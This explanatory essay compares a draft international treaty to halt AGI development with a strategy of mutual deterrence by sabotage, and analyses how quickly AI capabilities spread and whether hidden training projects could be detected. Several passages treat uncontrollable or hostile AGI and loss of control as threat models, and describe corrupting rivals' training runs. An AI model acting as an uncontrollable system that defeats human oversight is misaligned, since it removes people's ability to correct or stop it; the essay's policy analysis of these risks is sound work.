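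Consensus between two members also means that each has a veto. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, needs the Council's approval. On the draft's wording, China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of their own sites, and neither could be found in breach without its consent. To compensate, both countries would run their own verification programmes and receive everything the technical body learns. Each could then judge whether the other was complying, but it would have to act on its own intelligence rather than on a ruling that both accept.

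### What members would give up

The draft's main limits are on the number of chips that anyone may keep together and on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
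| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping or networking AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

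The treaty would cap AI training below its present scale. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the team's count between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The team also set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms, which get more capability from the same computing.

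People could keep using existing models. Developers have already published the parameters of many of them, so a treaty could not recall those models, but it could limit how much anyone retrains them.

The chip limit follows from the training limits. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, ten weeks to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster is therefore a poor way to train a forbidden new model but a better way to retrain an old one, for which the limit is 10²³. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, too much for most individuals but not for a company.

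Members would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster and move it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell whether a set of chips was being used for forbidden training, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

If the treaty limited only chips, AI could keep improving through better algorithms, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design of better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

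Scher and his co-authors call research bans normally a bad idea and say they take no pleasure in proposing one. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and that a final text should explicitly exclude things like spellcheckers. General methods developed for a harmless purpose would be harder cases, because a cheaper way to train a medical model might also make an AGI cheaper to train.

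### Refusal, withdrawal and the end of the halt

A country that stayed out of the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though it might still rent computing power from a member, under monitoring. Members could own and make chips as long as they accepted inspection, which would give a government that cares little about AI risk a practical reason to join.

If trade restrictions failed, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions against a state or group that was trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. A member using force would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex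 territory or overthrow a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate. These rules would apply to force against members as well as outsiders.

The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a member would not have to prove a rival's intent. But a government that carelessly let a company exceed 10²⁴ FLOP could become a target of force, and its main legal protection would be the requirement that the force be necessary and proportionate.

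A member could leave after giving twelve months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. The team admits that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Among other measures, the team suggests that the United States and China install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips.

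The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have had several years of success and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the technology. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power.

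The team accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but plans for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. It also thinks that having AI do the alignment research may not shorten the work, as some people hope, because early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem and developers may not be able to trust the ones that could.

These conditions are suggestions and are not in the treaty text. The United States and China would both have to agree to relax the limits, so either could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety.

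### Allies against a common threat

The United States and China would be making these sacrifices alongside their main rival. In an essay on the proposal, MIRI compares this arrangement to a wartime alliance. Winston Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it in 1941. Chinese Communists and Nationalists also paused their civil war to resist Japan. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual GDP on the war, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

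The more familiar comparison is with nuclear non-proliferation, which tries to keep weapons that some countries already have from spreading to others. The halt would bind the superpowers too, and it would stop the research that leads up to superintelligence, so anyone trying to build it secretly would have to do that research secretly as well. MIRI agrees with the policy researcher Helen Toner that containing dangerous AI is very difficult while the most advanced AI keeps improving.

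MIRI also likes the comparison to a wartime alliance because allies plan for peace. Governments designed the post-war financial system at Bretton Woods before the war ended. Governments would likewise use the halt to prepare for the technology they had postponed.

MIRI concedes that a critic could deny that the threat is clear, external or beatable. It replies that the danger will become clearer, and that people can imagine a data centre full of hostile geniuses as a foreign enemy and picture defeating it.

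This reply doesn't remove the biggest difference. Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when Churchill made his choice, and he could not hope to gain anything by building a German army of his own. AGI is a danger that each ally might also see as a prize. The alliance with the Soviet Union lasted about four years, but the halt may have to last decades. MIRI itself says that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. If the halt worked, no dangerous AGI would appear, and some people would conclude that there had never been any danger.

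The alliance comparison also explains why MIRI does not rely on deterrence. In the scenario MIRI finds plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to pause. Some other governments and companies in this scenario openly oppose a halt, and a few of them want unlimited wealth and power whatever the risk. MIRI thinks threats would not stop these few, so the others must make it physically impossible for them to build superintelligence.

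MIRI concedes in a footnote that it may be enough for worried states to fear that such people exist. Fear would give these states a motive to act, but it might also lead them to attack a government that would have backed down.

### Joining for fear of a rival's success

A government that thought alignment was easy could still want a halt, and could join a coalition to keep its rivals from getting AGI. A reader of MIRI's essay pointed out that an AGI that obeys its owner is terrifying if the owner is an enemy or merely reckless.

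This greatly widens the possible membership. Confident developers may see no safety reason to accept a halt, but their governments may accept one to avoid losing a race. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about people who mainly fear war, mass unemployment or misuse.

However, a government that joins because it fears a rival's aligned AGI has more reason to cheat than one that expects any AGI to kill everyone, since it might gain an enormous amount by secretly building its own. So the more members join out of fear of each other, the more the coalition has to depend on inspections.

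The reader had in mind a more modest arrangement, in which the United States and China would avoid fighting each other and keep AGI from everyone further behind, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear weapons. Each would share AGI's benefits with its allies and protect them from the other's AGI. This would leave fewer outsiders, but two governments would still be competing to build AGI. The reader could only hope that the governments would notice how hard alignment is before they finished building it.

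### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence addresses the same fear without a treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a strategy that Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out earlier that year in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The strategy is based on the claim that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into an advantage that nobody could overcome. A rival that expected this might not make the attempt.

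"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to destroying a data centre. A government would have reason to threaten sabotage whether or not it expected the rival's AI to be aligned.

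For the threat to work, a government has to see a dangerous project in time, recognise it as dangerous, and be willing and able to stop it. Suppose a state would gain *v* from dominating its rivals but lose *c* if they stopped the attempt by sabotage, which has probability *p*. The attempt is worthwhile, on average, if (1 − *p*)*v* is greater than *pc*, so deterrence works only if *p* is greater than *v*/(*v* + *c*).

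If the prize is worth as much as the possible loss, *p* must be above 50%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rival recognises the project in time, an 80% chance that it then dares to strike, and an 80% chance that the strike works. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 51%, which is barely enough. If the prize is worth four times the loss, *p* must exceed 80%, so the three chances, if equal, must each be about 93%.

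As the prize grows, the chance of failure needed to deter someone from pursuing it approaches 100%. A leader who expects unlimited wealth and power would gamble on a small chance of success. This is one way to understand MIRI's claim that threats cannot stop some people.

Rivals could still use sabotage to stop such a leader, but it would have to work every time. If each of the three chances were 95%, rivals would stop about 86% of attempts, and they would have only a 46% chance of stopping five independent attempts in a row.

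### Whether the threat would hold

Critics have concentrated on whether governments could see enough of their rivals' AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats this as the strategy's central weakness. A government can photograph a missile silo, but a decisive advance in AI might be a software change inside a building that looks the same as before.

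Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that projects must remain easy to sabotage. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Deterrence also needs security that is strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt a project. A spy with enough access to corrupt a training run may also be able to steal the model, which would bring the spy's own country closer to AGI.

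There is also no obvious moment at which ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but AI companies improve their models gradually, and no single improvement may seem worth a war. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, but if it acts early it may end up bombing a commercial data centre. The treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is crude, but everyone would know it in advance.

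The threat may also be hard to believe, especially if the project belongs to a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence risks military escalation. They think the situation would be dangerously unstable if developers made their projects so resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage that only missile strikes could stop them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford also doubts that the arrangement would hold.

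Hendrycks and Khoja defend deterrence as the best option available. They respond to concerns about escalation by starting from the premise that superpowers will threaten sabotage anyway. If that is right, rejecting the strategy would not remove the danger. Governments can only make the threats more or less orderly, for example by telling each other clearly what would provoke a response.

This is a good answer if they are right about how superpowers behave. It is less useful against hidden projects, because a clear warning does not help anyone find them. A government that suspects a project but cannot see it might strike on a guess.

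Unlike a race, mutual deterrence slows both sides down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think even successful deterrence would be unlikely to stop progress permanently, though it could hold back the most advanced systems for a while. They still consider it promising, particularly if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close.

Deterrence also does little to stop people with nothing to lose. Against them, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on non-proliferation, which means keeping chips and powerful models away from rogue groups.

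### Objections to leaving it to governments

Governments that control AI this tightly might abuse their power. The treaty would have them track chips and researchers, and Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse this tracking. They answer that the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They would limit abuse by defining the powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and requiring openness.

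Their comparison is fair if the alternative is a race to superintelligence. It is less reassuring about how people in countries without a vote on the Council would live through decades of a halt. Barnett and Scher give their own ratings of the risks in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

| Risk | Coordinated halt | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Low | Medium |
| Misuse | Low | Low |
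| War between great powers | Low | High |
| Lasting bad government | Medium | Medium |

People who favour a halt made these judgements. The low rating for war makes sense once the great powers have agreed, but it would be too optimistic if they had to impose the halt on a large country that refused. The treaty would make the use of force more predictable among its members, but a country outside it would have made no promise not to retaliate.

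A halt would also delay any benefits from more advanced AI. Scher and colleagues would keep today's AI services and allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. They accept that people would still lose some benefits and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they argue that governments would never tolerate a 10% chance of catastrophe from any other technology.

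That argument counts the whole risk, but the benefit of a halt is only the part of the risk it removes. If decades of research lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%, most people would probably think the wait worthwhile. If the chance fell only to 9%, the wait would be much harder to justify to someone whose disease a better AI might have cured. Deterrence would sacrifice fewer such benefits, because governments would leave most AI development alone.

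The signatories might also race in secret. The treaty leaves chips and chip factories in place, so a government that broke it could move fast. Destroying the chips and factories might force that government to spend a decade or more rebuilding. The drafters decided against this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and because governments would be less likely to sign a treaty that required it. They are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to use force would be enough.

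They also describe how the treaty might unravel. Leaders could start weighing the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. This could happen even if no one cheated, as long as each side suspected the other, so the treaty needs inspections that can clear an innocent government as well as catch a guilty one.

Deterrence has a similar problem, because a government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its projects and protect them better, and both make the threat less effective.

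### What each plan asks of governments

| | Treaty | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Give up its lead in AI, restrain its companies and admit Chinese inspectors | Leave its best projects open to sabotage, and avoid going to war if it happens |
| China | Stop trying to catch up, register its chips and admit American inspectors | Keep the means to watch and disrupt American projects, and leave its own exposed |
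| Smaller states | Accept limits and inspections under rules they do not control | Depend on the great powers, with little ability to sabotage anyone themselves |

The treaty requires more at the start, because both great powers would have to be worried enough to act, and the team said neither was in mid-2025. The team therefore proposes building up to it gradually, starting with joint declarations and confidential exchanges of information.

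Deterrence can begin without a treaty, but its conditions may become harder to meet over time. The burden is greatest for whichever country is ahead, because it has the project most worth sabotaging and would have to leave it vulnerable year after year. If that country were confident of winning, it would be tempted to protect its project instead.

Smaller states matter despite their limited influence. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status complicates any treaty. Scher and colleagues would model Taiwan's role on its nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the non-proliferation treaty.

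A smaller country could also host an outsider. Under the treaty, Washington and Beijing would both have an interest in stopping the outsider, and could together cut off the host's chips and trade. Under mutual deterrence, one of them might protect the host as an ally, and an attack on the outsider's data centre could start a war between great powers, which deterrence is supposed to prevent.

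## How fast the ability to build AGI spreads

The number of countries that could host a project outside the coalition depends on how hard AGI is to build once somebody has done it. If only three or four organisations could follow the leader within a decade, a coalition might persuade all of them to join. If hundreds could follow within two years, it would probably miss some, whether it relied on a treaty, threats or its lead. Yudkowsky's figure of five followers within two years was a guess.

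The ability to build new AI models has spread quickly in the past. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. About a year later, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released a model of similar size. Within roughly another six months, about six developers had one, including some in South Korea and Israel. Size is a poor guide to quality, and some researchers thought the Chinese models were significantly worse. But BlueDot worries that if one developer builds dangerous AI, many others could follow this quickly, before anyone has worked out how to make it safe.

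### How outsiders catch up

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year as chips and algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. It also estimates that algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing, grows about threefold a year. Together these cut the cost by a factor of about 3.9 a year, so a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $4 million to match in four years.

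*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify pictures with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This cost fell at almost the same rate.

Outsiders learn better algorithms from published research, though the leading companies now publish much less of it. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, and also through leaks and independent rediscovery. A company can also learn from a rival's success that a result is possible, even if it doesn't learn the method.

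An outsider can skip most of the training by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot take back the copies. Stealing a private model's weights also lets an outsider skip this training, but only the thief gets a copy. A group that stole an AGI would need enough chips to run it but would not need to know how to build it.

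Distillation is slower than theft but does not require breaking in. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities for 3% of the computing. A company can make distillation harder by refusing to serve its rivals, but it can't easily sell a model to the public while hiding the model's answers.

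These channels would give outsiders different things. Someone who downloads a weak model may not be able to build a strong one, and knowing the right algorithm is not enough for an outsider who lacks the chips. Even a coalition that guards its weights perfectly could lose its lead if an engineer took knowledge of its algorithms to a new employer, though that employer would have to pay for its own training run.

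### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leader, gets more performance for the same money.

In their model, a developer invests money, *i*. Hardware turns this into computing, *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*), and algorithms turn the computing into performance, *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)). Both functions improve over time. A large company reaches any new ability first, followed by a smaller company, and by the time an individual can afford it, the large company has reached a better one.

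The leader may even pull further ahead. Large developers have increased their budgets faster than others, and they can hire the people most likely to discover better methods. Their advantage shrinks where there is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves performance on that task.

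For an ordinary product, the performance effect may matter most, because customers usually want the best model. The access effect matters more if a fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the first AGI costs 100 times what an outsider can spend. If costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, the outsider can afford to build one after ln 100 / ln *g* years, or about 3.4 years when *g* is 3.9. The leader may have a far better system by then, but that does not delay the outsider unless the leader uses the system to interfere.

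A better system could still help people survive the outsider's AGI, provided it is aligned and defence is strong enough. Pilz and colleagues also consider models that nobody can control. Leading developers might recognise the danger and refuse to deploy such a model, but falling costs would still make it affordable to more and more people. Their lead might also shrink faster, because developers who stop to work on safety improve their models more slowly.

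### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best private ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

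The statistical test favors open-weight models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times on random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. If catching up required a higher score outright, the average gap would be six months. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

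In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best private models of February, a gap of four months.

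AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as a private model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks and the simulation had no defenders. Its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is shorter than the six to ten months it found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

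The gap may be larger on harder tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, was far behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggests distillation may be the reason. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

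These figures measure how soon anyone can get a copy of such a model. They do not show that anyone could train one, because well-funded companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot build most of the leading open-weight models. If these companies stopped publishing their weights, a small group would have to train its own model or steal one, and would probably be much more than seven months behind.

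The leading companies' models are also close in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models on a single capability scale and found that the best model's score rose by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress.

A company can also lose first place within weeks. In Epoch AI's scores, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro 23 days later. Google retook the lead in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI passed it two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro. Some of these differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the companies may have been level. A coalition with only one of them would have had almost no measurable lead.

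### How better methods would erode a compute limit

A legal limit on training compute weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose training an AGI with present methods would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model that is not an AGI. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need methods 500 times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, reaching that level takes ln 500 / ln *g* years.

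The treaty would still require inspectors to approve training runs above 10²² FLOP, so the table also gives the time until training AGI would require no approval.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until AGI fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Until AGI fits under 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 times | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

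The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others. They started from a formula for a model's error in predicting text, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants. They treated each year's improvement in methods as equivalent to multiplying *N* and *D*, and estimated the multipliers from models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates of about three or four times a year, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei.

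However, the 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. It leaves out later stages of training, where developers have recently made large gains.

The sixfold rate is Ho and colleagues' central estimate from 2025. Within a family of similar models, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of training compute rose by one. Better methods raised the leading models' capability by 0.297 units a year at a fixed amount of compute. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so a year of better methods was equivalent to multiplying compute by *e*<sup>1.77</sup>, or about 6. But the 0.168 is based on only twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama, and the plausible range for the rate runs from no gain to 50 times a year. The limit would never weaken if there were no gain, while at 50 times a year AGI could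 be built within it after 1.6 years.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest rate. For each level of benchmark score, it measures how fast the least compute any model had used to reach that level fell over time. The weighted average was a factor of about 60 per year, and the median was 16. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

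A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that a few wasteful models had inflated the result. For example, one of the steepest trends starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, but nobody had discovered a revolutionary method in between. When the author removed the two models the critic had named, the average fell only to 44. The critic accepted this, agreed that a threefold saving per year was too low for followers, and predicted a roughly thirteenfold saving by September 2026 for one level of performance.

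Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", since companies rarely disclose how much compute they use and may train their models to do well on the tests. I would therefore not read the table as a forecast, but a fixed limit seems unlikely to last for decades if research continues at anything like its present pace.

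### Why a halt on research would slow the erosion

All these rates come from years when companies spent heavily on better methods and trained ever larger models. Under the draft treaty's research ban, fewer people would look for improvements and nobody could publish them. If the ban cut the yearly gain to 1.5 times, AGI would take about 15 years to fit under the limit. That rate is invented, because nobody has observed a ban of this kind.

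The cap on training compute might itself slow progress. In experiments discussed in Epoch AI's newsletter, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few good ideas at ever larger scales, and a cap would end the growth in scale. The experiments were tiny by modern standards, so the pattern may not hold near 10²⁴ FLOP.

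If a halt began before anyone built AGI, outsiders also could not train on an AGI's outputs or steal its weights. The 60-fold rate measures how quickly others reproduce an ability that some model already has, often with help from that model's outputs. The fast rates are therefore more relevant to a coalition that builds AGI and then tries to stay ahead.

Better data may explain much of the recent progress, and people could keep improving data without large clusters. They could also use existing models to help with forbidden research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automated research could make algorithms improve even faster, and concludes that inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller amounts of compute.

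Lowering the limit would become harder each time. After 5.7 years of threefold yearly gains, the limit would have to be cut to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to keep the original 500-fold margin. Sixteen H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, can do that much computing in about a day and a half. The treaty would then have to cover much smaller collections of chips, including many that people use for other purposes.

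### Why there may be only a few contenders

Others argue that AGI will be too expensive for more than a handful of organisations to build. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 58,000 H100 chips for 100 days. The chips would cost about $1.8 billion at 2025 prices, not including buildings, electricity, staff and failed experiments.

The cost of training frontier models has risen, even as the cost of reaching any given level of ability has fallen. Pilz and colleagues say that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Companies also differ widely in how much computing they use for training. Epoch AI estimates about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, though its estimates for American models are speculative, and between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for several leading Chinese open-weight models. Pilz and colleagues also think that a few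 cloud companies probably own a large share of all AI computing, which would let governments watch most of it by regulating those companies.

This argument is good for predicting who will build AGI first, but weaker for predicting who will build it second, because later developers need less compute. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than seven months after Grok 4, and it scored slightly higher on Epoch's index with an estimated 1/86 of the compute. Grok 4 may have been unusually wasteful, so the comparison may exaggerate the usual saving. But once methods were 500 times more efficient, about 116 chips, costing under $4 million, could do the work of the $1.8 billion cluster in the example.

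So a coalition might face only a few serious rivals at first and many later. The early period is the best time for an agreement, since a few governments could bring every contender into it. Relying on staying ahead would be risky then, because the contenders may be only months apart.

### Using the delay to adapt

Helen Toner argued in 2025 that the delay before a dangerous ability spreads is best used to adapt to it. On this view, governments should expect the ability to become widely available and prepare for that, instead of relying entirely on preventing its spread.

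People can already do much of this work for hacking. AISI describes the gap between private and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest guarding against biological attacks by controlling laboratory equipment as well as screening DNA orders, which would help even if everyone had a model that could explain how to make a pathogen.

Adaptation is less promising against an AGI that nobody can control. Against an AGI that could defeat every available defence, a longer delay would help only if people used the time to learn how to align such systems or to stop others from building them. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to restrict such abilities. They recommend keeping advanced models' weights private and giving access only to responsible researchers, which would also leave more time to adapt to less dangerous abilities.

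Defenders already have little time. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, from the private models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that its measurements do not predict when open-weight models will match these models. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, defenders would have had until between August and November of that year.

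## Whether a hidden project could be found in time

Better training methods let an outsider build the same AI with fewer chips, and fewer chips are easier to hide. An agreement to limit AI therefore needs verification, which means using inspections, records or technical means to check that parties comply. Deterrence needs similar checks, because a government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found.

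### How large a hidden project would be

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. A training run typically gets about 40% of that, so one chip does roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Less precise arithmetic is faster and could cut the chip counts below by more than half. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW for each chip and its share of the server.

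| Training run | Chips needed for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 10 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the earlier example of an AGI | 40,000 | 50 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 100 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them set a ceiling on training: Scher and colleagues' treaty at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷. A run above the highest ceiling would need as much power as some 90,000 American homes, which is hard to hide. But that ceiling would permit the AGI in the example, which takes only half as much computing. (Both of those proposals would also require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards.)

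A ceiling of 10²⁴ has the opposite problem. Inspectors would probably miss some violations, because eighty chips fit in a shipping container. Some misses would be tolerable, because building an AGI with present methods would take 500 times as much computing, but this margin for error shrinks as methods improve.

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it until somebody installs it in a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today. If tracking failed, governments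 could halt production at a handful of plants. Nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but matched only 15% of them to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites, and governments with sales records and inspectors would do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, and the AGI in the example would need 4% of those.

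Smuggling gives some idea of how well governments track chips now. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, argues that smuggling has significantly undermined these controls. Its central estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

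Epoch made its own estimate in two ways. It added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, then allowed for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell. The combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been diverted by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's AI computing. It depends heavily on a guess that investigators and reporters had discovered about a quarter of the diverted computing. Epoch based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the true share could be from 10% to 80%.

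Recent prosecutions show how people get chips past export controls. In October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, over servers worth more than $300 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors say he told manufacturers the buyers were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where American sellers need no licence, and then had freight companies send the servers on to China. One order was for 27 servers containing H100s. If each held eight chips, as is common, those servers alone could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about four and a half months.

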